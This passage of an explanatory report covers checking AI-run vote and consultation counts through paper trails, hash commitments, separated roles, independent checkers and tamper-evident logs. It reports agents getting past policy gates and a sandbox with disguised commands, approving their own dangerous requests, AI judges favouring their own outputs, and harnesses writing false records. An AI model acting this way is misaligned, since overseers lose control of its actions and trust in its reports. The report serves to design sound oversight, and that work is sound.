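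The clerks' count sheet distinguishes the two worlds, since it shows 10,050 ballots in one and 10,000 in the other. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only the lines that exist and still verifies with 50 ballots missing. Zhao proves this as a separate corollary, which also covers hash chains, a way of linking log entries so that later edits can be detected.

The result assumes that the executor never invents an entry, which is generous, given that Claudius reported a visit to the Simpsons' house. Dropping the assumption doesn't make the log better evidence of correctness, because even more histories could then lie behind the same lines. The lemma also applies directly to misreadings, since a line that records ballot 3,117 as a footbridge vote fits both a footbridge mark and a misread playground mark. But dropping the assumption does make the log weaker evidence of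 a violation. In Zhao's model, the agent's own log can help to prove a violation because anything in it must have happened. If the executor may invent entries, a line for a ballot that nobody else has seen could mean that the ballot was stuffed or that the executor made up the entry.

The independent writer's accuracy is also an idealisation. Clerks who count 10,000 ballots by hand may be off by two or three, so a small mismatch is a reason to recount before blaming the AI. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. If the clerks forget to empty a second ballot box, its ballots will be missing from both the count sheet and the log, and the two will still agree.

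### Software independence

Election specialists faced a version of this problem two decades earlier, with touch-screen voting machines that stored votes only in memory. In one American election, a system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes had room for only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) cites this as a fault that tests run alongside the election would probably have missed.

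A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The software may fail unnoticed, as long as someone could still find out that the result is wrong. In the strong form of software independence, officials can also correct the result without holding the vote again. The difference between the strong and weak forms may be purely legal. A paper trail gives the strong form if it can serve as the official ballot, but only the weak form if the law lets officials use it to expose an error but not to replace the result. The town's by-law should therefore state that the paper prevails over the AI's log.

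Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Confirming that a machine runs the certified program, which a laboratory has tested, does not show that the program is free of errors. Test runs can miss malicious code that recognises when it is being tested. Rivest also doubts that adding a second electronic system from a different vendor would solve the problem, because both records would still depend on software. These objections apply at least as strongly to a language model, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its code.

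US federal voting guidelines adopted the principle in 2021. Jamroga and colleagues then tried to formalize it mathematically and found that the original wording left a good deal out. Their main addition is that software independence is a property of a voting system together with a stated set of audits, where an audit is any check on the evidence the system produces. In one of their versions, the set must contain a single audit that works for any votes and any software fault. Each run must either give an outcome that correct software could have produced or have some chance of failing that audit. The audits in the set must also be lawful and affordable. If the town keeps good paper ballots but then passes a by-law ordering the clerk to shred them at midnight, its count stops being software-independent even though the software hasn't changed.

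"Some chance" can be very small. Jamroga and colleagues describe an audit that compares one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. If 201 of the town's 10,000 ballots were misread in favour of the footbridge, enough to reverse the result, this audit would reveal a misreading about once in fifty attempts, and it would still satisfy the original definition.

The original wording also did not penalize false alarms, so read literally it would allow a system that rejected every result. Jamroga and colleagues therefore track two numbers, the largest chance of rejecting a correct outcome and the largest chance of accepting a wrong one. If a coin toss, fair or biased, decides whether to reject a result, the two chances add up to 1. An audit counts only if they add up to less than 1. A full hand recount brings both to zero, provided the paper ballots are trustworthy and the right people voted.

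That proviso is broad, because the formal treatment assumes that everything except the suspect software behaves as it should. A check in which one official counts the paper alone and compares the total with the machine's would satisfy the definition, even though that official could announce any winner. Rivest argued that an electronic register of voters with no paper record fails the test, since nobody could check how many people had voted. But Jamroga and colleagues don't include the software that checks eligibility in the software under suspicion. A contractor could therefore truthfully call its count software-independent even if nobody could catch an error in the register.

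### Fixing the inputs first and drawing lots last

Writing the claims down early achieves little if someone can change the ballots or the rule after seeing the result. A commitment, which is a published hash of the data, guards against this by fixing the data without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in one common version. Changing a single pixel of a scanned ballot produces a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

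In the town, the order of events would be:

1. Before polling day, the council publishes the counting rule, including what happens to faint marks and ties. The clerk publishes a hash of the AI's version number and written instructions.
2. When voting ends, the clerks mix, stamp and scan the ballots. They publish the number of ballots and a single hash of all the images.
3. The AI reads the images, and the clerk publishes a hash of its log and totals.
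4. Someone rolls dice in public, to break a tie or to choose which ballots the checker will examine.

Each step prevents a particular kind of cheating. If the footbridge had led by 100 votes with 300 faint ballots set aside, whoever decided afterwards whether faint marks count could have decided the vote. The hash of the images lets a checker confirm that the files are the ones the clerks scanned before the AI ran, but the checker needs the paper ballots to tell whether the clerks scanned them properly. The town publishes the hash rather than the images because a resident who had sold a vote could add a distinctive scribble to the ballot and point to its image as proof. The log is already fixed when the dice pick ballots for checking, so it is too late to correct only the lines for those ballots.

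Ties show why random choices should be made outside the software. Rivest held that software may break a tie either way without violating software independence, since both results are legal. Jamroga and colleagues noticed that a program could therefore always break ties in favor of the footbridge over the playground, and nobody could detect the bias from one election. They suggest breaking ties with something like a coin toss that the public can watch.

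Lotteries offer more room for cheating. Suppose the town has 30 allotment gardens and 120 applicants, so each has a one in four chance. If the executor can run the draw ten times in private and publish whichever run it likes, a favoured applicant has about a 94% chance of winning at least once. Publishing the seed, the random number that drives the draw, wouldn't expose this, because anyone who reran the draw with that seed would get the published result.

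The clerk first publishes the hash of a numbered list of applicants and the exact formula for turning a seed into winners, and names the time and place of the dice roll. The dice then supply the seed. Anyone who later obtains the list can repeat the draw. If the dice were rolled first, whoever numbered the list could reorder it until a friend won.

Commitments can fail in some simple ways. If the clerk publishes hashes of two different lists, the clerk can later reveal whichever list is convenient, so the town should recognise only one hash, published in one named place, with copies held by people the clerk doesn't control. A hash also hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. If a file contained only the word "footbridge" or "playground", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it and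 keep that string secret until the file is opened. Finally, a valid hash doesn't show that the entries in a list are genuine, because a list of forged entries can be hashed in the same way.

### A perfect count of the wrong responses

The British vaping consultation of 2023 nearly became an example of that last weakness. If officials had given all 118,756 responses, including the 90,835 from bots, to a flawless counter, it would have reported support for restricting disposable vapes at about 19% instead of 79.6%. That wrong result would still have satisfied every claim in the town's table except eligibility.

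The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that officials noticed duplicates and bursts of responses from a few internet addresses, and also looked for data that didn't fit the path a person takes when filling in the form by hand. IBTimes UK wrote of duplicated wording, but TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* reported that the bots gave only multiple-choice answers, so the duplication was probably in the boxes they ticked. If so, an AI summarising the written comments would have found nothing odd in them.

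The telling evidence was therefore about how the responses arrived, which an organiser can't collect afterwards. On 16 October, four days after the consultation opened, officials added internet addresses to the list of personal information they collect, according to the update history of the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023). It is unclear whether they began collecting the addresses then or only disclosed that they were collecting them. Either way, a body planning a consultation should decide, before the first response comes in, which of these details it needs.

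Someone who opposed the restrictions could not have checked the removals from the government's account alone. The government called the identification unambiguous, and a mismatch with the form's own path is good evidence of automation, but the account gives no threshold for speed or for the number of addresses. The department that proposed the restrictions had discarded 76% of the responses, and nearly all of the discarded ones opposed the restrictions. By Zhao's standard, an outsider without the submission records would have to call it undecidable whether every discarded response was automated. Nothing suggests that the department got it wrong. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) noted that researchers from Edinburgh and Bath later saw signs of a coordinated campaign in the responses, though they couldn't establish who had organised it.

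Screening out bots doesn't settle who is eligible. The government also received 307 responses from people or organisations that disclosed links to the tobacco industry. It analysed them with the rest but disregarded their views when it set policy, citing an international treaty on tobacco control. A response can therefore count towards the published percentages but not towards the decision, and a rule written in advance should specify which of the two it covers.

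Real people who use AI to write their responses are a harder case. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, by the anti-tobacco campaign group Génération Sans Tabac, describes a tool that offered users eleven "important aspects" to raise, ten of them arguments against stricter regulation. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. A test for bots would pass these responses if a person had submitted each one. But a ban on AI drafting would shut out residents who need help with writing. One workable rule is to accept an AI-drafted response if the person confirms the final text, though confirmation doesn't prove that they read it.

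Strict screening can also exclude legitimate respondents. If the town allowed only one response per internet address, it would exclude most residents of a care home with a shared connection. It could instead examine responses from shared addresses more closely, and keep every excluded response in a separate file that the checker can open. It could also publish the result with and without the exclusions. When the two figures are 79.6% and 19%, readers can see that the choice of which responses to include affected the result far more than any counting error.

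## Dividing the roles and choosing an independent checker

The five claims about the town's vote depend on records from the clerks, the residents, the council, the observers and the AI, so the town has to decide who may do what to each record. Businesses that handle money have long dealt with this through separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single party can make an error or commit fraud and then hide it. For example, a shop's cashier takes the money, and a bookkeeper who never touches it reconciles the accounts.

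### From two keys to audit controls

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock needing one. If different people or programs hold the keys, a single accident, deception or breach of trust can't open the lock.

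*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) focuses more on false entries in business records than on leaked secrets. In its example of a purchase, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so someone who orders goods that never arrive can't also get the bill paid. In the paper's model, staff can change important data only through approved programs, each program writes to a log, and whoever approves a program may not run it. Because employees can still collude, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

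The US standards agency NIST includes both ideas in its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties it must keep apart and to set its systems' permissions to match. AU-9 requires it to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion. For an AI that counts votes, AC-5 would mean that the AI's account can't write to the checker's files, and AU-9 would mean that the AI can't edit the log afterwards.

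### Five roles for the town

The table divides the town's count into five roles. Signing here means attaching a digital signature, a string computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone can use the signature to confirm who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since.

| Role and holder | May read | May write | Signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake: the clerks | The electoral roll and the ballots | Stamped numbers, scans and the count sheet | The number of ballots and the hash of the scans |
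| Execution: the AI, run by the contractor | The counting rule and the scans | One file of readings and totals | That file, when the run ends |
| Recording: the county archive | Each signed file as it arrives | Its own log of what arrived and when | Each log entry |
| Checking: an outside auditor | Everything, including the paper | Its own readings and a verdict | The verdict |
| Publication: the town clerk | The signed files | The public notice | The notice |

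The restrictions on each role matter more than the permissions. The AI can't write to the folder of scans, so it can't alter an image to match its reading. The dice roll that picks the auditor's ballots still happens last, after the archive has the AI's file. The auditor can read everything but can't edit the AI's readings, so any correction to a misread ballot goes into the verdict, and both versions stay visible. The auditor should read each ballot before looking at the AI's answer, because people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen.

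A small town may not have five separate bodies. Merging intake and publication would do the least harm, and they are already partly merged because the clerks work for the town clerk. Handling the ballots wouldn't help the town clerk announce a false total, because the notice would still contradict the file in the archive. But the town clerk might withhold an unwelcome verdict, so the auditor should send a copy to the archive and have the right to publish it.

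The town should never merge execution and checking. An AI that checks its own count is likely to misread the same faint marks again, and a contractor that supplies both systems can adjust the checker until it agrees with the count. Merging execution and recording is nearly as bad. In a paper vote, the auditor could still discover from the ballots that the declared winner was wrong, but in an online consultation the record may be the only evidence available.

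Giving intake and checking to the same people is also a bad idea, though the reason is less obvious. If the clerks who store the ballots overnight are the only people who check the count in the morning, they could swap ballots during the night, and the check would confirm whatever result they wanted.

### A test of separated roles with AI agents

File permissions may not be enough to contain an AI agent, because it can try routes nobody thought to block. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a division of roles for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate then allows it, refuses it or asks for a person's approval. An executor carries out only what has passed the gate, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 written rules, not a language model. Jing assumed that the agent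 was trying to get round the rules or that an attacker had taken it over, but that it couldn't write to the gate, the rules or the log.

The benchmark has 313 cases, including harmless file work, openly dangerous commands and dangerous commands in disguise. A disguised command might refer to a protected folder by an unusual form of its name. With no protection, 98.3% of the disguised attacks that could run succeeded. A gate that checked the text of each command reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Jing then added an operating-system sandbox, which limits where a program can write regardless of how the command is worded. The rate fell to 7.7%, but the system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), because the sandbox permitted a smaller area than the gate did.

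The division of roles alone still let through three in ten of these attacks. This gives the town a reason to run the AI on a computer with no connection to the clerks' or the archive's files, rather than depend on a gate to detect bad requests.

The 7.7% comes from Jing's model of how the sandbox behaves. In a test on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 usable attacks (7.6%) took effect, but they weren't the ones the model had predicted. One deleted a file on a different disk volume, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletion. Jing built the system and the benchmark, and ran everything on a single computer.

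Jing also tried instructing three language models to seek approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These counts include cases where the model asked for confirmation, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. They would be lower if an attentive person answered. The models were also inconsistent. Given the same case five times, a model made the same decision every time in only 49% to 71% of cases.

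Two details of the approval process would be useful to a town. In an early version, an agent could obtain approval for one file and then swap in another. After Jing made the executor check the file's hash just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3%. The auditor should likewise sign the exact file that the town clerk publishes, not just "the result of Tuesday's count". Jing also made each approval valid only once, after finding that agents could reuse old ones. In the town, that would stop anyone from attaching the verdict on a first count to a recount.

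Jing found four faults in the system by running attacks against it and none by reviewing the design. One fault, a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, had made the system look safer. A town could similarly plant fifty false readings in a trial count and see whether the auditor's procedure finds them.

The experiment didn't cover agents that work together to defeat the controls. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If one contractor supplied separate agents to count, record and check, the design would look right, but the roles wouldn't actually be separate.

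### Swiss control components

Swiss law requires this kind of division for internet voting, which some cantons offer on a trial basis. Under the Federal Chancellery's Ordinance on Electronic Voting (2022), voters must be able to use codes they receive on paper to check that the system registered their votes as cast. Auditors must be able to check that the result reflects the registered votes. Both checks rely on control components, separate computers that each process the votes and supply part of the evidence. The components work in groups, and the system must expose any manipulation as long as one component in each group works correctly, even if nobody knows which one.

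This is stronger than taking a majority vote among machines, because three corrupt components can't outvote an honest fourth. It fails only if every component in a group goes wrong, so the rules emphasise that components should differ from one another and that different people should run them. Swiss Post, which supplies the system in use, runs four online control components on different operating systems with separate teams. An intruder or a corrupt administrator would have to get into all four, but a mistake in software they share could make them all fail at once.

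The town can apply the principle without cryptography. If the archive and observers from both campaigns each hold a copy of the AI's file, any one of them can expose the town clerk for publishing an altered version.

### Why a second copy of the model is a poor checker

In Anthropic's lunchroom shop, Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic observed that they shared many blind spots, as one would expect. Anthropic had hoped that a manager would stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

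A checking program catches fewer of the AI's errors if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose the AI and the checker each misread 2% of the town's 10,000 ballots. If their errors are independent, the checker misreads 2% of the AI's 200 errors, so both are wrong on about 4 ballots, and comparing their readings exposes the AI's other 196 or so errors. If the checker repeats half the AI's errors, both are wrong on 100 ballots. Because there are only two projects to choose from, both give the same wrong answer whenever they misread the same ballot, and comparing their readings doesn't reveal the error.

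Whether the checker repeats the AI's errors can decide the vote. Suppose the AI counts 5,200 votes for the footbridge, but 250 of those ballots were really for the playground, which actually won by 5,050 to 4,950. Clerks look at the paper ballot wherever the AI and the checker read it differently. An independent checker with a 2% error rate would miss about 5 of the 250 errors, and the corrected count would show the playground ahead by about 90. A checker that repeated half the errors would miss 125, and the footbridge would still appear to win by 150.

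The worse checker, which repeats half the AI's errors, also makes the count look more reliable because it agrees with the AI more often. The two disagree on 200 ballots, so they agree on 98% of the total. The AI and the independent checker disagree on 392 ballots, because each misreads 196 that the other reads correctly, so they agree on 96.08%. A contractor could advertise the 98% figure as proof of quality.

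Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with the similarity measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They take the observed agreement, subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance, and divide by the largest value that difference could have. For a choice between two options, independent errors score 0 and identical errors score 1. Two independent readers with 2% error rates agree 96.08% of the time, so the checker that repeats half the errors scores (98 − 96.08) / (100 − 96.08), or 0.49.

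### How often separate systems share errors

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Engineers once hoped to get independence by having different people write the same program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and ran each version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, around ten times as many as independence would predict, and in the worst cases eight failed at once. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

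Language models share errors too, with the added reason that developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company.

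Newer models follow the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges' choices of the better of two responses with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one.

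If two ballot readers with 2% error rates had an error correlation of 0.56, both would misread the same 114 or so ballots, more than in the example where the checker repeats half the errors. Nobody has shown that this correlation holds for ballots, since choosing the better of two responses is a different task from reading a mark. But it suggests that the example's assumption isn't alarmist.

Adding AI judges helps less than their number suggests. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, Hossain and colleagues calculate the effective number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Their main panel of ten small open-weight judges (models anyone can download) had a correlation of about 0.21, making it equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. A panel of three strong judges was equivalent to only 1.4. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain,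 not how often the majority will be right. On one set of questions, the majority vote of the three strong judges was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of eleven.

Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. A town might therefore do better with a less accurate checker of a different kind, such as an older program built only to read marks, as long as people settle each disagreement by checking the paper ballot. The table compares three checkers for an AI that misreads 200 ballots.

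| Checker | AI errors it misses | False alarms | Ballots for people to reread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads 2%, independently | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Misreads 2%, repeating half the AI's errors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Misreads 5%, independently | 10 | 490 | 680 |

The 5% checker is the least accurate of the three, but it misses a tenth as many errors as the checker that repeats half of them. It also requires people to look at 680 ballots instead of 200. At half a minute per ballot, looking at all 680 would take one person under six hours.

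A different design doesn't guarantee different errors, as Knight and Leveson found. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated too. It lists unstated grading conventions among the possible reasons, though its data couldn't distinguish between those reasons. If the town's rule doesn't specify whether a tick outside the box counts, two quite different programs may guess the same way. Clearer instructions may then prevent more errors than adding a third program would.

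The town can measure how often the AI and its checker make the same mistakes before polling day. Clerks could prepare 1,000 hard-to-read test ballots with known answers and have both systems read them. If each system misreads 100, independent systems would share about 10 errors, while 50 shared errors would mean that the checker repeats half the AI's mistakes. Ordinary ballots would be less informative, because two independent systems that each misread 2% of 1,000 would make only 20 errors each and probably share none. Some overlap is unavoidable, since every system will misread the faintest marks. The test is therefore better for choosing between candidate checkers than for certifying one as independent.

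For decisions about people, shared errors also weaken the right to a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the gap is legitimate, because models may agree that a person is unsuited to the job. But someone whose grant application was rejected by an AI has little reason to consider a similar AI's review an independent second opinion.

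### Checkers that favour their own work

When the checker judges something the executor wrote, such as a summary of consultation responses, it may prefer the work of a model like itself. This bias doesn't arise if the checker reads the ballots afresh. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries when comparing summaries of news articles. When a model was trained to recognise its own text, its preference for that text grew roughly in proportion to how well it recognised it. On one of two sets of articles, labelling another author's summary as the model's own could lead both GPT models to prefer it.

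The tendency persists in recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so writing better answers gave a model no advantage in this comparison. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the gap by only 0.09 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

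Models probably favour their own answers partly because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when strong models favour their own answers, those answers are mostly the better ones. But in Ansari and colleagues' study, even models whose answers ranked among the weakest favoured themselves, which answer quality can't explain.

Using another company's model removes the most direct form of the problem but not all of it. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model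 Preference Bias* (2026) reports similar favouritism among models that handle images as well as text, with signs of it between models built on Qwen.

A checker that goes back to the original material is less likely to be swayed by how a report is written. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment with 936 AI research agents, in which agents that reviewed only the text of a paper missed flaws that reviewers found by running its code and data. The checker of a consultation should likewise get the original responses and sort a sample of them into themes before it sees the executor's summary.

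### Who chooses and pays the checker

A checker may read every ballot correctly and still have reasons not to report what it finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, had auditors who were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

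Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants in that group also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

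The auditors produced these results without better instruments or more training. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. A town that adopted only the fixed fee, for example, couldn't count on an 80% improvement.

If the town's contract let the contractor hire the auditor, the contractor would be like a polluting plant that chooses its own auditor. It could also try five checking programs and keep the one that agreed most often with its AI, which would favour whichever program shared the most errors with the AI. The council isn't neutral either if it has already said it wants the footbridge. It would be safer for the county to draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified people and pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict. Someone else could then reread fifty of the ballots the auditor checked,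 chosen by rolling dice.

If the town can't afford an outside auditor, each campaign can name a reader, and the two can read the same ballots separately. The playground's reader has an incentive to look for ballots wrongly counted for the footbridge, and the footbridge's reader has the opposite incentive, so they are unlikely to agree on a false result. A public consultation seldom has two organised sides of equal strength, and the ministry that pays for the analysis often wants the responses to support a particular policy. It is therefore more important in a consultation that somebody outside the ministry chooses and pays the checker.

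## Keeping a record the executor cannot write or alter

When the town's AI finishes its run, the county archive receives the signed file of readings and logs its arrival. The archive can show whether anyone changes the file after that, but not whether it was true and complete on arrival, unless the archive also holds a record of the count that the AI didn't write. Cryptographers largely solved the problem of detecting changes years ago, but few AI systems provide any way to check whether the original file was true and complete.

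### Chaining the entries

A tamper-evident log is a record in which people can detect later changes to the entries. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. In the AI's log, line 3,118 would hold the reading of ballot 3,118 and the hash of line 3,117. If someone later changes line 3,117 from "playground" to "footbridge", its hash no longer matches the copy in line 3,118. Updating that copy changes the hash of line 3,118, which then no longer matches the copy in line 3,119, and so on to the end of the log.

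A contractor who holds the whole log can recompute the remaining 6,883 lines in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, producing a valid chain with a false reading in it. Cutting lines off the end is even easier, because the first 9,950 lines of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that write genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain reveals accidents and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

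The remedy is to give the final hash and the line count to someone else. If the archive holds both, the contractor can't change, remove or reorder a line without causing a mismatch.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 paper on secure audit logs with the hash-chain technique and with clearly stating its limit. The chain protects entries written before an intruder takes over the machine, but nothing guarantees that later entries are true. A town that doubts the AI itself has no earlier entries it can trust, because the AI has written the log from the first line.

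### An inclusion proof for ballot 3,117

To check one line against the end of a hash chain, an auditor has to hash every line that follows it. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. A program hashes each of the 10,000 lines, then joins the hashes of lines 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same with lines 3 and 4, and so on, leaving 5,000 hashes. It repeats the pairing on those hashes, and whenever the number is odd, the last hash moves up unpaired. After 14 rounds, a single 32-byte hash remains, called the root. Changing any line would change the root.

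Suppose the archive holds the root and the auditor's dice then pick ballot 3,117. The contractor sends line 3,117 and 14 other hashes, which together make up an inclusion proof. The auditor checks it as follows:

1. Hash line 3,117.
2. Combine the result with the hash of line 3,118, which gives the hash for that pair.
3. Combine that with the hash for lines 3,119 and 3,120, and then with the hash for lines 3,113 to 3,116. The result now covers eight lines.
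4. Continue in the same way, doubling the range each time. After the thirteenth supplied hash, the result covers lines 1 to 8,192.
5. Combine it with the fourteenth, which covers lines 8,193 to 10,000, and compare the result with the archive's root.

If the two match, line 3,117 is the one the contractor committed to before the dice were rolled, because a different line would produce a different root.

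A proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs 14 hashes, because 13 doublings reach only 8,192 entries and 14 reach 16,384. Together the hashes take up 448 bytes, the size Zhang (2026) measured in *Right to History*. Zhang cites a 2009 paper by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, who showed that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

The town could manage without a hash tree, since the auditor can hash a file of 10,000 lines in a moment. Inclusion proofs are more useful when people should see only their own entry. In a consultation with 64,600 responses, like Canada's, the organiser could send each participant 16 hashes without revealing the text of anyone else's response. The hashes would prove that the file given to the AI contained the participant's response, but not that the AI had read it.

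A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with everything in an earlier version. Suppose the archive takes one root after line 8,192 and another after line 10,000. The first root is also the hash that covers lines 1 to 8,192 in the finished tree, so the contractor only has to send the hash for lines 8,193 to 10,000. If combining it with the first root produces the second, the earlier lines are unchanged. Most other lengths need more hashes, but the number grows as slowly as it does for inclusion proofs.

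### Witnesses against a second version

A contractor could also prepare two logs and show a different one to each campaign. Both would pass every test described so far. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this and simpler kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the final event, and adding Merkle trees detected them at all ten. Neither method detected any case where the log split into two versions. The researchers caught those only by comparing each version with roots they had stored outside the system beforehand.

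A tamper-evident log therefore needs outside witnesses, people or systems that keep the roots they receive and compare them. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013 to protect the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Companies that issue certificates record them in public Merkle-tree logs, and anyone who finds two inconsistent roots from one log has evidence that its operator has shown people different histories. In the town, the archive and both campaigns could read the root aloud to each other before anyone rolls the dice.

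Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish their roots on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls. They project that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They acknowledge that a timestamping service or an existing public log may be simpler and cheaper if the parties can agree on one in advance. For example, two campaigns that both accept the county archive don't need a blockchain.

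### A valid seal on a false record

A record has integrity if its entries have not changed since someone wrote them, and it is complete if every event was entered. Auditors also distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened. Zhao takes this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. A hash chain protects only integrity, so it does not prevent someone from leaving out events or entering ones that never happened.

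Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much this matters for AI agents. They studied the harness, the program that runs a language model as an agent: it passes messages to the model, carries out the commands the model requests and writes the record of the run. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove that conduct.

In one experiment, a programming harness called aider kept a hash chain over its own record and was made to write that record falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was designed to, because nobody had changed an entry after aider wrote it.

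The researchers also found gaps they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one command per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for a single command and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It refused replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Such gaps were uncommon overall, but nothing in a record showed whether it had one.

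An audit of 16 agent frameworks found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgements from the source code. Another company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the last one partial credit. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

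### How much a careful reader can notice

An auditor who can't rely on the seal could try to spot a false record by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, each for at most seven minutes, and gave the records to three language models and to human volunteers. The readers were good at finding what had gone wrong in the software. The three models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

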